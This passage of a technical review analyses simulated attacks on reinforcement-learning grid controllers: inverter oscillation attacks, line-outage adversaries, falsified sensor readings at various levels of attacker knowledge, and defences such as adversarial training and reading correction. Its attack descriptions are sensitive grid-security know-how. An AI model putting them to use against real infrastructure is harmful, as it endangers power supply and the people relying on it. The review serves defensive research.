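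In another line of work, the attacker controls its own devices on the feeder. Fischer, Memmen and colleagues introduced Adversarial Resilience Learning in 2018, a method in which agents learn by exploring a system under pressure from an adversarial agent. Each agent scores the same grid state by its own goal, so a voltage that is a failure for the operator can be a success for the attacker. Researchers later extended the method to simulations that combine a grid, an energy market and a communication network.

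In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues apply the idea to the oscillation attack mentioned earlier. Their grid is a standard medium-voltage test network, in which the attacker controls the plants at three buses. Inverters at six others follow a fixed rule that adjusts reactive power according to the latest voltage:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t - D\,(V_t - 1),$$

within each inverter's capacity. $D$ is the step size. Because each setting starts from the previous one, the inverters keep adjusting until the voltage returns to 1 or they run out of capacity.

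The attack uses this correction against the grid. It follows an earlier analysis by Ju and Lin, who showed that an attacker can cause nearly twice the damage its own reactive power would allow. To see why, suppose the attacker can move a bus's voltage by 0.04 p.u. in either direction, and the honest inverters together can do the same.

| Stage | Attacker's effect | Neighbours' effect | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
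| Attacker injects | +0.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Neighbours correct | +0.04 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| Attacker reverses | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.92 |
| Neighbours correct | −0.04 | +0.04 | 1.00 |
| Attacker reverses again | +0.04 | +0.04 | 1.08 |

The attacker could never push the voltage outside the range from 0.96 to 1.04 on its own. But each time it reverses direction, its neighbours are still correcting its previous move, and their correction adds to the reversal. The attacker does not need a map of the grid.

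In the first of three steps to test the attack, Veith and colleagues reproduced it with the sun fixed at summer noon and no other consumers. The attacking plants alternated between full injection and full absorption, and the second voltage peak was higher than the first.

The next simulations added changing weather and demand to test whether ordinary fluctuations would hide or disrupt the attack. In the July data, the voltage exceeded 1.25 p.u., and after two or three oscillations the simulator could no longer find a power-flow solution. Strong sunshine made the attack more damaging. Demand could help or hinder the attack, depending on whether it moved the voltage in the same direction as the attacker.

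In the third step, a SAC agent replaced the fixed attacker. It observed only voltages near its own plants and received a reward for pushing their average away from 1 p.u. It learned to alternate its output even though the reward did not directly encourage oscillation. It also switched much faster than the fixed attacker, which, unlike the agent, had to wait 25 steps between reversals. Veith and colleagues credit the agent's greater effect to its discovery of the neighbours' step size, but without a test of a fixed attacker that reverses equally fast, the benefit of learning is hard to separate from that of speed.

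The set-up exaggerates the danger. Veith and colleagues rated each plant at 50 MVA, almost 80 times the constant load at a bus, so that the attack would show quickly. They suggest that wind farms could be this large. The model leaves out inertia and grid codes (connection rules that limit, for example, how fast a plant may change the voltage). They write that an operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation, and they rate the threat to real grids as low.

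### What could apply to learned neighbours

The neighbours' response is delayed whatever rule they follow, because any controller that corrects the voltage it last read can still be applying that correction when the attacker reverses. A learned agent could even be easier to exploit. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, agents choose a new reactive power setting at each step and can reach it without ramping up. If they fully cancelled the previous disturbance each time, an attacker who reversed at every step would cause twice the deviation it could cause alone. Agents that responded only weakly would add less.

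Learned agents, unlike the fixed rule, may be able to stop correcting for a compromised neighbour. In Wang and colleagues' design, each agent sees the reactive power of the other inverters in its region, so it could learn to recognise one that keeps reversing. Agents trained only with cooperative partners have had no reason to learn this. An attacker in another region would also be harder to recognise, because the agents would see only its effect on the voltage.

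Unlike the rule, a neural network has no single step size that an attacker could discover and exploit, and its response may change with the load, sunlight and recent voltages. This could make the neighbours harder to synchronise, or it could give the attacker sudden jumps to exploit. Shereen and colleagues' attackers had difficulty learning to exploit the learned microgrid controllers, which favours the first possibility, but those attackers falsified readings and did not control a generator.

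Veith and colleagues suggest that an adaptive controller, possibly a learned one, could reduce the effect of their attack, but they leave testing this to future work. The closest experiments use a learned agent as a defender from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020), the agent shifts the voltage-response curves of uncompromised inverters by up to 0.05 p.u. in either direction to damp oscillations caused by compromised ones. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022) has the same goal and also addresses voltage imbalances. These agents train with an attack in progress, so their performance would not show how ordinary voltage agents behave when a trusted partner starts attacking.

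The 2020 design trains a single agent on the average of the inverters' observations, then runs a copy on each inverter with local readings. An attacker who found a voltage pattern that misleads one copy could use it against all of them. Li and colleagues found that sharing one network among all agents usually reduced robustness across their tasks, and they give this shared weakness as one reason. They add that inverters at different points on a feeder need different strategies. Separate networks would remove the common weakness, but a hijacked inverter could still mislead its neighbours by changing the voltage they share, without tampering with their data.

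## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

An operator can keep a trained agent's parameters secret more easily than it can guard every meter and line. That secrecy protects the grid to the extent that attacks weaken when the attacker knows less. Only a few grid experiments allow an estimate of this effect, by running attackers with different knowledge in the same simulator.

### Why results from different papers cannot be compared

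Comparing a white-box result from one paper with a black-box result from another can lead to the absurd conclusion that an attacker does better by knowing less. Chung and Zhang's attacker has the agent's whole neural network, and its FGSM attack lowered the mean reward by 228%. Chen and colleagues' attacker can only query the agent, yet it lowered the PPO agent's reward on the 6-bus grid from −0.13 to −5.91, a drop of about 4,400%.

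Most of the gap arises because the drop is a percentage of the starting reward. Chen and colleagues' agent started with a reward close to zero, so even a small loss is a large percentage, and on their 39-bus grid the same attack gives a drop of about 430%. The two papers also differ in grid, agent, reward formula and budget, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. Each comparison below therefore uses results from a single study.

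Papers also define the labels differently. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, counts an attacker as gray-box if it has some of the agent's parameters, structure or training methods, or partial information about its training environment. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) uses "black-box" for two attackers who would be gray-box under that definition. One knows the training environment, the algorithm and the network's architecture, but not its random initialization. The other knows neither the initialization nor the algorithm, but can train a substitute agent on the same task.

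Grid researchers mostly follow the 2017 usage. The transfer attacks described next are labeled "black-box", although in each case the attacker could train in a simulator of the same grid the target controls.

### Line attacks prepared against a different agent

Pan and colleagues, whose learned adversary disconnects lines to cause blackouts, also tested whether an adversary trained against one agent harms others. They trained adversaries against the KAIST agent, the NANYANG agent (third place in the 2020 WCCI competition) and a ready-made D3QN agent, then tested every adversary on all three. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, with standard errors.

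| Adversary trained against | KAIST under attack | NANYANG under attack | D3QN under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 ± 0 | 98 ± 20 | 27 ± 3 |
| NANYANG | 118 ± 6 | 186 ± 17 | 27 ± 5 |
| D3QN | 444 ± 0 | 409 ± 2 | 25 ± 0 |

Knowing the target was not decisive, since agents did not always fail soonest against the adversary trained against them. KAIST failed soonest against its own adversary, but NANYANG lasted only about half as long against KAIST's adversary as against its own. The D3QN agent failed at about the same time whichever adversary it faced.

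Training can miss the best strategy, so the white-box attack may not be the upper bound on a learned adversary's strength that Pan and colleagues describe. The adversary trained against NANYANG evidently missed a better strategy, as did Shereen and colleagues' attackers on learned microgrid controllers.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the adversary learns which lines are critical instead of exploiting one agent's quirks. The D3QN results fit their further claim that a stronger training opponent produces a stronger adversary. D3QN is a weak agent that lost the grid after 128 steps even without an attack. An adversary that may attack once every 50 steps can attack at most three times in such a run, so it gets little information about which lines matter. When tested against other agents, the adversary trained on D3QN left KAIST running for 444 of its 790 steps and NANYANG for 409 of 451. The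 zero standard error for KAIST suggests that the adversary chose the same lines in every repeated test.

The claim about critical lines is harder to accept in general. The transfer test has no random attacker, but Pan and colleagues' main experiment does, and in it the KAIST agent lasted 55 steps under random outages and 44 under load-weighted ones. The same agent lasted 118 steps against the adversary trained on NANYANG and 444 against the one trained on D3QN, so both adversaries did less damage than either baseline. The procedures differ slightly, but in the learned adversaries' favour, because the transfer test records the worst of three attacks on each agent. Only the KAIST-trained adversary seems to have learned something that holds for every agent. Pan and colleagues do not publish the lines each adversary chose, so readers cannot check whether the adversaries found the same ones.

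#### What secrecy would have bought

Pan and colleagues infer that hiding an agent's code or training algorithm is not a sufficient defence. An attacker who had practised only on KAIST cut NANYANG's survival by 78%. Secrecy would have helped KAIST more, since an attacker with only NANYANG to practise on would have needed almost ten hours to black out the grid instead of an hour and a half. The blackout would still have come on the first day of a three-day scenario.

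This attacker still knew a lot. It trained on the same grid as the target, with realistic load and generation patterns, and during the attack it saw the grid's true state and could open lines. KAIST's winning policy was also available to copy, which an operator's private controller would not be. Pan and colleagues did not train an adversary on an outdated or inaccurate grid model, so their results don't show how much an operator would gain by keeping the grid data secret instead of the agent.

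KAIST performed best in normal operation, much better than NANYANG, but NANYANG survived longer against adversaries trained on either agent. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because NANYANG consists of two agents and takes the action with the higher expected reward. An attacker would then have to find outages that defeat both.

### False readings prepared against a different agent

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, a load-shedding study by Wan, Zeng and Sun, tests whether false readings computed from one agent also work against others. The attacker computes the readings from the SAC agent's network and feeds them to the DQN and PPO agents, whose parameters it does not use. The table shows averages over the five recovery-targeted attacks.

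| Agent under attack | Attacker's knowledge | Loss of reward, relative to no attack | Rise in bad recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Its own parameters | about 9 times | about 34 points |
| DQN | SAC's parameters only | 8.46 times | 27.25 points |
| PPO | SAC's parameters only | 3.71 times | 14.98 points |

Wan and colleagues write the increases in the bad recovery ratio (the share of time that voltage spends below the required curve) as percentages, but they must mean percentage points, because the SAC agent's ratio rose from 0.007 to about 0.35, which is a fiftyfold increase. (Their text gives 35.78 for SAC, a little more than their results for the individual attacks imply.)

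The transferred readings still worked, but how much strength they lost is uncertain because the target changed along with the attacker's knowledge. SAC faced only the white-box attack, while DQN and PPO faced only the transferred one. PPO may have suffered less because the attacker did not know its network, or because it was more robust and would have withstood a white-box attack too. Separating these explanations requires testing every combination of substitute and target, as Pan and colleagues did, with each agent serving in both roles.

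Wan and colleagues conclude from the gap between DQN and PPO that attacks transfer better from continuous to discrete actions than in the opposite direction. They did not test the opposite direction, since all the false readings came from SAC, whose actions are continuous. A simpler explanation for the gap is that DQN has only two choices at each bus, shedding 20% of the load or nothing. If a false reading changes its decision to shed, shedding there stops completely, whereas PPO may only shed less. Discrete actions seem to have protected Broda-Milian and colleagues' battery agent, but it had 20 choices instead of two.

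The ranking of the attack methods also changed with the attacker's knowledge. Against SAC, repeated FGSM caused the largest loss of reward. Against the other two agents, the JSMA methods, which alter only a few readings, caused an average loss of reward 2.692 times larger than the FGSM family did. Repeated small steps may fit the false readings too closely to peculiarities of one network that the others don't share.

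Wan and colleagues did not test random noise, but it would probably have had little effect on SAC's voltage recovery, since even the untargeted computed attacks hardly changed it.

### What queries cost

An attacker with query access knows less than one who has the agent's parameters, but unlike a transfer attacker it gets its information from the real target. For each reading $i$, estimating the gradient of the attack's objective $L$ takes two queries:

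$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(s + h e_i) - L(s - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ picks out reading $i$. Estimating the gradient once for an agent with $d$ readings takes $2d$ queries. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020), a study of controllers in electric delivery vehicles, notes that this takes a lot of computation for an image but a negligible amount for a short list of measurements. Chen and colleagues' attacker needed only the sign of each estimate to choose a direction. It computed for half a second at each control step, while training the agent took more than 100,000 interactions.

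The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time. The battery agent has 31 readings, so one estimate would take 62 queries. A query attacker that refined its false readings 100 times, as Broda-Milian and colleagues' white-box attacker did, would need 6,200 queries for a single hourly decision. The controller normally receives one set of readings an hour, so any log of its inputs would show the extra queries. The attacker could avoid this by querying a private copy, but someone who has stolen a working copy probably has the parameters as well.

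The agent's output also matters. If the agent chooses from a fixed list and outputs only its choice, a tiny change to a reading usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. For such agents, Chen and colleagues' attack compares the probabilities that the agent assigns to the actions, which a working controller does not need to send out. Ziqi Zhang's query attack on a distribution grid shifts all the readings at once in random directions, so the number of queries does not have to grow with the number of readings. But each query returns the agent's estimate of its future reward, an internal quantity that an eavesdropper on the control signals would not see.

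None of these studies measures how much less damage an attacker does when they can only query the controller than when they know its parameters. Chen and colleagues tested only the query attack, and Zhang did not measure damage.

Tjhay and colleagues test two deliberate attackers, neither of which has the agent's parameters. The one that learns by practice may also use much larger false values, so the test does not isolate the effect of practice.

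### An attacker who only listens

The battery study by Broda-Milian and colleagues includes the least informed attacker that still computes its false readings. This attacker does not query the agent and has no simulator of its surroundings. It works only from an imitation of the agent trained on recorded readings and actions. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that anyone able to alter the readings can probably also record them. They tuned the imitation on one simulated run covering a full year of hourly data, and did not report how well the attack would work with only a week of recordings.

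The attacker with full knowledge and the one with only a recording both tried to swap charging and discharging, so their results can be compared. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker with full knowledge raised the PPO agent's electricity score by 0.08, while the one with only a recording, who used an imitation of the agent, raised it by 0.03. For SAC, the attacker with full knowledge raised the score by about 0.36 with a budget of 0.05, if that agent's normal score was close to PPO's 0.88. The attacker with only a recording raised it by 0.12 with a budget of about 0.06. For both agents, the attacker with only a recording achieved roughly a third of the effect.

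Part of that gap comes from the method rather than the attacker's knowledge, because the imitation attack used a single gradient step while the white-box attack refined its false readings 100 times. An attacker could also refine false readings against an imitation, although Wan and colleagues' results suggest that heavy refinement transfers less well.

Attackers who know less are also easier to detect. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that changes above 0.03 are statistically detectable in this simulator. The listening attacker needed changes of about 0.13 to cancel the PPO agent's savings. Keeping the network secret would therefore help an operator who checks the readings, because the attacker would have to choose between a weak attack and a detectable one.

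### Knowing the grid, the agent, or what does harm

An attacker with partial knowledge might know the grid but not the agent, or the reverse. The transfer attackers in the studies by Pan and colleagues and Wan and colleagues knew the grid. Attackers who know the agent but not the grid are more common than the literature's labels suggest. FGSM and PGD need no model of the grid, so Chung and Zhang's "white-box" attacker could have known nothing about the feeder's lines and transformers.

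Not knowing the grid should matter most to an attacker with a specific physical target. Chen and colleagues avoided needing a model of how the grid responds by attacking one step at a time, but planning their grid manipulation attack over a whole day would require one. They did not test a second attacker that had such a model, so it is unclear how much more damage it would have done. No study covered here compares an attacker that knows only the grid with one that knows only the agent on the same target.

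The studies do allow a comparison involving a third kind of knowledge, which is knowing what wrong action would do harm. The table compares Broda-Milian and colleagues' untargeted white-box attack with the imitation attack that aimed to swap charging and discharging. The scores are for grid electricity, and the building without a learned controller scores 1.

| Agent | No attack | Full parameters, any wrong action | Imitation only, charge and discharge swapped |
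|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.88 | 0.89 (budget 0.05) | about 0.91 (budget 0.05) |
| SAC | probably about 0.88 | 1.02 (budget 0.05) | about 1.00 (budget about 0.06) |

The eavesdropper with a harmful goal did about as well as the attacker who had the entire network but no such goal. The load-shedding experiment also suggests that a harmful goal can make up for not knowing the network. Untargeted attacks that used SAC's parameters raised the bad recovery ratio by only 0.2 points, while targeted attacks transferred without access to the victims' parameters raised it by 15 and 27 points. The victims were different, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

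An operator cannot keep secret which control decisions are harmful. Any power engineer knows that voltage may not recover if nobody sheds load after a severe fault, and any household with a battery knows not to charge it when power is expensive. Knowledge of the grid still matters for getting false readings past the bad-data check.

### How much of the damage needs no knowledge at all

Random interference requires no knowledge of the agent, so every experiment that varies the attacker's knowledge should include it as a baseline. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) tested game-playing agents and found that false inputs computed without access to the target transferred well, but reduced scores no more than random noise did. The computed inputs had the advantage that the attacker could use them to make an agent misbehave at a chosen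 later moment. A load-shedding agent matters only in the seconds after a fault, so control over timing could be more useful to an attacker than a larger average loss.

The table lists the grid studies that vary the attacker's knowledge. It also lists two studies that include a random baseline but test only attackers who lack the controller's parameters.

| Study | Knowledge levels compared | Random baseline | Effect |
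|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Copy of the target, or copy of another agent; full simulator in both cases | In the main test, not in the transfer test | KAIST, normally 790 steps: 18 with its own adversary, 118 and 444 with the others. NANYANG, normally 451: 186 with its own, 98 and 409 with the others |
| Wan and colleagues | Target's parameters (SAC), or another agent's parameters (DQN, PPO) | None | Bad recovery ratio up 34 points for SAC, 27 for DQN, 15 for PPO |
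| Broda-Milian and colleagues | Target's parameters, or a record of its readings and actions | Yes; no significant effect on consumption | PPO's electricity score up 0.08 with parameters, 0.03 with the record |
| Zhang | Target's parameters, or queries that return its value estimate | Noise, but much larger than the attack | Uncertainty score only, no count of damage |
| Chen and colleagues | Queries only | Yes, with the same stated budget | 6-bus PPO lost 2.98 of reward under noise and 5.78 under attack |
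| Tjhay and colleagues | No parameters; estimated gradients, or learning by practice | Yes, imitating ordinary faults | Fewer than 2 actions changed per 1,000 steps with gradients, 53 with practice |

In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, random outages did most of the damage that a learned adversary did. They cut the KAIST agent's survival time by 72% as much as the adversary did on the 14-bus grid and 97% as much on the 118-bus grid. For the PARL agent, the figure was 89%. These percentages somewhat overstate the relative effect of random outages, because survival time cannot fall below zero.

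Random noise usually did much less damage than deliberately falsified readings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, noise caused 12% to 21% as much loss as the attack for both A2C agents and the topology agent, and about half as much for the 6-bus PPO agent. For the planner on the 6-bus grid, noise caused two thirds as much loss as the attack, but both losses were tiny.

Hiding these agents' parameters would therefore protect better against falsified readings than against line outages. On the 118-bus case, an attacker who knew nothing about the KAIST agent and chose lines at random blacked out the simulated grid in less than five hours on average.

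## Experiments on defences

Keeping an agent's parameters secret gives only partial protection, so researchers have tried to make the agents harder to mislead. Most retrain the agent while an attacker interferes with it. Others train it to react less to small changes in its readings, or leave the agent unchanged and screen its readings. Any of these defences can look effective against a weak attack, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on which attacker the researchers tested against and whether it could adapt to the defence.

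### Adversarial training against line outages

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks during training so that it learns to cope with them. Pan and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\theta'}\; J(\theta, \theta'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, $\theta'$ for the attacker's, and $J$ for the agent's expected total reward. The attacker looks for the strategy that hurts this agent most, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against such an attacker. One way to solve the problem is to train the two in turn, so that each keeps adjusting to the other. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that this converges slowly and does not make agents more robust. They left it to future work and solved an easier problem, in which the attacker stays fixed and only the agent learns.

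The attacker was the learned adversary that disconnects lines. The KAIST agent trained for 100 rounds without it, then for another 100 rounds with it. At each step, the adversary observed the grid and could disconnect a line, and the agent then observed the result and responded. Starting from an untrained agent made training difficult, perhaps because such an agent lets the grid fail so quickly that it learns little from each run.

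The table shows the average number of steps survived, out of 864 (three days), on the 118-bus case. Each row is a KAIST agent with different training.

| Trained against | No attack | Random line | Load-weighted random line | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 738 ± 26 | 65 ± 13 | 44 ± 4 | 46 ± 10 |
| Random line | 746 ± 59 | 102 ± 32 | 141 ± 7 | 24 ± 8 |
| Load-weighted random line | 776 ± 9 | 91 ± 40 | 108 ± 22 | 39 ± 16 |
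| Learned adversary | 864 ± 0 | 308 ± 32 | 419 ± 7 | 333 ± 16 |

The hardened agent survived about seven times as long as the undefended agent under the learned adversary, and it completed every scenario when there was no attack. In one example, both agents lost the same line. The undefended agent let another line overload at the next step, and its grid collapsed soon after the sixth step. The hardened agent spread the load and kept its grid running.

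The hardened agent also did much better against both kinds of random outage, which are weaker attacks that it had not met in this training. Agents trained on random outages lasted somewhat longer under random outages, but under the learned adversary they lasted no longer than the undefended agent.

Even so, the hardened agent kept the grid running for only about 28 hours under the learned adversary, long enough for the adversary to attack six or seven times. Its score in those runs was −39.0, on a scale where doing nothing on an unattacked grid scores 0.

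#### The attacker did not adapt

The adversary in the last column was trained to defeat the original KAIST agent, and Pan and colleagues did not train a new one against the hardened agent. The result of 333 steps therefore comes, in effect, from a transfer attack. The adversary seems to have been out of date, because the hardened agent survived slightly fewer steps (308) under random outages, and an attacker trained properly against it should do at least as much damage as one that picks lines at random. So 333 steps is not a worst case, and a retrained adversary might have caused a blackout much sooner.

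An agent tested against the same attack it was trained on can also do well by learning that attack's pattern. Suppose two neighbouring buses always have nearly equal voltages, and the training attack raises one reading by 0.05 p.u. and lowers the other by the same amount. The agent can learn to average the two readings, which cancels the attack.

| | Reading at bus 1 | Reading at bus 2 | Average | True voltage |
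|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New attack, same limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In the top row, the agent detects the low voltage and switches on a capacitor. In the bottom row, the attacker raises both readings, so the agent does not detect the problem and the voltage stays below the limit. Testing only the first attack would make the defence look perfect, even though an attacker with the same budget could still mislead the agent completely.

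Peter and Korkali's test of their two-policy topology agent was similarly narrow. They used one fixed-rule opponent and did not compare the agent with any other controller. They cite earlier work in which an improved rule-based controller performed about as well as learned ones, but they left such controllers out because learned agents are in theory more flexible.

### Adversarial training against falsified readings

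Chung and Zhang applied adversarial training to their volt-var agent on the 123-bus grid. For the first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated days, the agent trained on accurate readings, because strong attacks at the start can make training unstable. After that, each update used falsified readings with a probability of one half. They trained one agent against FGSM and another against PGD, and tested each against both attacks over 50 days.

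| Agent trained on | Reward, no attack | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate readings | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| FGSM attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

The PGD-trained agent had no voltage violations under either attack, so training on the stronger attack again protected against the weaker one. The FGSM-trained agent had none under FGSM and 257 under PGD, which is about five a day and 95% fewer than the undefended agent.

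The attacks still reduced the PGD-trained agent's reward, by 1.76 points under PGD and 2.43 under FGSM. With no voltage violations, the voltage penalty is zero, so the drop must have come from equipment wear, battery use and power losses. The agent made 8.69 device switches an hour under FGSM and 6.24 under PGD. An attacker who wanted to wear out regulators could still make some progress against this agent.

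FGSM also reduced this agent's reward more than PGD did, even though PGD searches more thoroughly. Chung and Zhang call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary and infer that an agent that withstands it will withstand weaker gradient attacks. In their test, this inference held for violations but not for reward.

#### How much the attacker could adjust

FGSM and PGD calculate each false reading from the gradient of the network under attack, so unlike the adversary that disconnects lines, they have no training that can go out of date. Chung and Zhang report how much each attack lowered the hardened agents' $Q$ estimates, which suggests that they recalculated the attacks for each agent. If so, the attacker adjusted to the hardened agents' weights.

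The attack otherwise kept the same limit of 0.1, target action and settings as in training, and could still alter only voltage readings. Nobody trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against the hardened agents, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests on walking robots showed that an agent can easily withstand one gradient attack and fail badly under a better one. A fairer test would include a trained attacker, a range of limits and falsified battery readings.

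The published training algorithm also leaves unclear whether the agent practised choosing actions from false readings. Each stored record contains the current state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the algorithm falsifies only the next state. The update uses that false state to estimate future reward, but corrects the network's output only for the current state. If the current state is always the true one, the agent never practises acting on a false reading and instead learns to avoid situations in which one would lower its estimate of future reward. If the falsified state becomes the current state of the following step, the agent practises both. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between these two versions.

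### Training the policy to react less

Instead of showing the agent particular attacks, a designer can penalise it for acting differently when its readings change slightly. A typical training objective adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta) + \kappa \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference between the agent's action probabilities under the true reading $s$ and a false one $\hat s$, and $B(s)$ is the set of false readings the attacker may use. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much ordinary performance the designer will give up for steadier behaviour. This added term, called a regulariser, uses the earlier bound on how much reward an attacker can remove.

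Yang, Liu and Wu (2024) used a regulariser of this kind for solar inverters that share voltage control. According to Chung and Zhang, it limits how much falsified readings can change the action probabilities. The method also uses an attention mechanism, a part of the network that weighs information from the other agents and identifies the most influential ones as conditions change.

The penalty worsens normal operation because it makes the controller react less to all readings, including true ones. On the one-bus feeder, the droop rule $q = -k(m-1)$ responds to a reading $m$ with strength $k$. Without control, the voltage is 1.03 p.u. on a mild day and 1.07 p.u. on a sunny day. The table compares the rule used earlier ($k=5$) with a weaker one ($k=1$) when the attacker lowers the reading by 0.05.

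| | $k = 5$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mild day, true reading | 1.020 | 1.027 |
| Mild day, reading lowered | 1.037 | 1.032 |
| Sunny day, true reading | 1.047 | 1.064 |
| Sunny day, reading lowered | 1.063 | 1.068 |

The attack moves the voltage by about 0.017 p.u. under the stronger rule and 0.005 p.u. under the weaker one, so the weaker rule is much more robust by the penalty's measure. But on the sunny day the weaker rule exceeds the 1.05 p.u. limit even without an attack, and its voltage under attack is also higher than the stronger rule's. A moderate penalty need not weaken the policy that much. It can remove a sudden jump in the policy's output, such as the learned policy's jump at 0.987 p.u., while leaving the ordinary slope mostly intact. Choosing $\kappa$ therefore requires testing the agent on its hardest normal days as well as under attack.

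#### Training for the worst forecast error

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System*, by Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos, addresses uncertainty in power injections, which grows as feeders gain solar panels and electric vehicles. The method adapts DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, to control both switched and continuously adjustable devices. The inner part of training picks the worst state within a range around the forecast, and the outer part adjusts the agent to do better in that state.

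Suppose the noon solar forecast is 6 MW, with a likely range of 4 to 8 MW, and each megawatt raises a feeder's voltage by 0.01 p.u. from 1.00. At 6 MW the voltage would reach 1.06, and the inverters would have to lower it by 0.01 to meet the limit of 1.05. At 8 MW they would have to lower it by 0.03. An agent trained for the worst case would absorb three times as much reactive power as the forecast requires, and the extra current would waste energy in the lines on most days. Training for a wider range would give more protection but waste more energy.

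Chung and Zhang's summaries of both methods include no figures for the protection gained or the performance lost. Chung and Zhang also criticise most earlier studies of robust voltage control for testing with random perturbations. A regulariser should look good in such tests, because random errors are usually far from the worst ones.

### Correcting the readings of a load-shedding agent

The defences in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* alter the trained network's input and leave the network itself unchanged. The load-shedding agent reads a short history of voltages and remaining load. Wan, Zeng and Sun reason that an attacker will mostly change the newest entry, which influences the decision most. They also reason that successive entries are similar in normal operation because the simulator samples them quickly. Their defence finds the past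 entry that differs most from the newest one and uses it as the best guess at the true values.

One version copies that old entry over the newest, and the other swaps the two. In the example below, a bus is recovering slowly after a fault, and the attacker reports the newest voltage as 0.95 p.u. so that the agent sheds no load.

| | Oldest | | | | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True voltages | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
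| After the attack | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Newest entry replaced | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Entries swapped | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

In both versions the newest entry is now 0.08 too low, but the agent can see from it that the voltage is still dangerous. Without an attack, the defence would also replace 0.78 with 0.70, and the agent might shed slightly more load than necessary. This fits the measured results. With either defence in place and no attack, the SAC agent's average reward fell about 5%, from −2,301 to −2,415, and voltage recovery did not change.

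The next table shows the SAC agent's bad recovery ratio, the share of time that voltage is below the required recovery curve, under attacks that use the agent's own parameters. The ratio is 0.007 without an attack.

| Recovery-targeted attack | No defence | Newest entry replaced | Entries swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.143 |
| Repeated FGSM | 0.394 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 0.369 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
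| JSMA | 0.362 | 0.082 | 0.176 |
| JSMA with momentum | 0.361 | 0.083 | 0.177 |

Replacing the newest entry cut the average ratio from 0.35 to 0.09, and swapping cut it to 0.13. Replacement worked better against four of the five attacks, and swapping worked better against repeated FGSM. The worst result matters most because an operator cannot choose the attack, and there the two defences are almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.177. With either defence, voltage spends more than 20 times as long below the curve as it does normally. Wan and colleagues write that using the replacement defence fully brings the ratio below 5%, which does not match these figures. The table may show results with the defence active for only part of the time.

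The defence worked better against false readings computed from another agent's network. In that case, replacing the newest entry cut the DQN agent's penalty by a factor of about 7.8 and the PPO agent's by a factor of about 3.8, which nearly cancelled the damage.

#### An attacker who knows about the defence

Wan and colleagues discuss this case without testing it. They expect an attacker who knows about the defence either to spread the changes evenly over the whole history, which would weaken the attack, or to concentrate them on an old entry, which might not affect the defence. They also apply the defence at random steps, with an adjustable probability, so that the attacker cannot predict when it will be used. But in their own tests, protection fell as the defence was applied less often.

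Spreading the changes weakens an attack only if their total size is limited. If the limit applies to each reading separately, as in most of the voltage experiments, the attacker can change every reading by the full amount. The attacker may not even need to plan this, because falsifying every reading as it arrives soon fills the agent's whole history with false values, including the old entry that the defence restores. The defence is therefore most useful in the first moments of an attack, or against an attacker who can alter only the latest data.

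### Flagging readings that look unfamiliar

Ziqi Zhang's 2026 study, which tested falsified readings on a distribution grid, uses a warning signal as its defence. It relies on the tendency of separately trained neural networks to agree about situations like those in training and disagree about others. The agent has several copies of the network that judges its actions, and each copy predicts a distribution of possible total rewards instead of one number. Dropout, which randomly switches off some connections, produces further variants of each copy.

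The uncertainty score is the average squared distance between these predicted distributions and their average. Suppose four copies each predict one definite total for the day. In a familiar situation they predict −95, −100, −100 and −105, and the score is 12.5. In an unfamiliar one they predict −60, −90, −110 and −140. The average is still −100, but the score is 850. If all four predicted the same broad distribution of outcomes, perhaps because passing clouds made the day hard to predict, the score would be zero. Zhang measures that kind of uncertainty separately and treats it as ordinary risk.

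#### Detection and false alarms

The main test used a European low-voltage grid with 907 buses, on which the agent controls generators, batteries, capacitors and a transformer. Zhang tested whether the score separates normal days from unusual ones, including days with falsified readings, random noise, demand surges, price spikes, clouds, or load and weather records from other sources.

| Method | Chance that an unusual day scores higher than a normal one | Normal days flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unusual days |
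|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score, 11 copies | 98.6% | 5.8% |
| Uncertainty score, 5 copies | 97.9% | 7.8% |
| Kernel density estimate | 97.7% | 5.9% |
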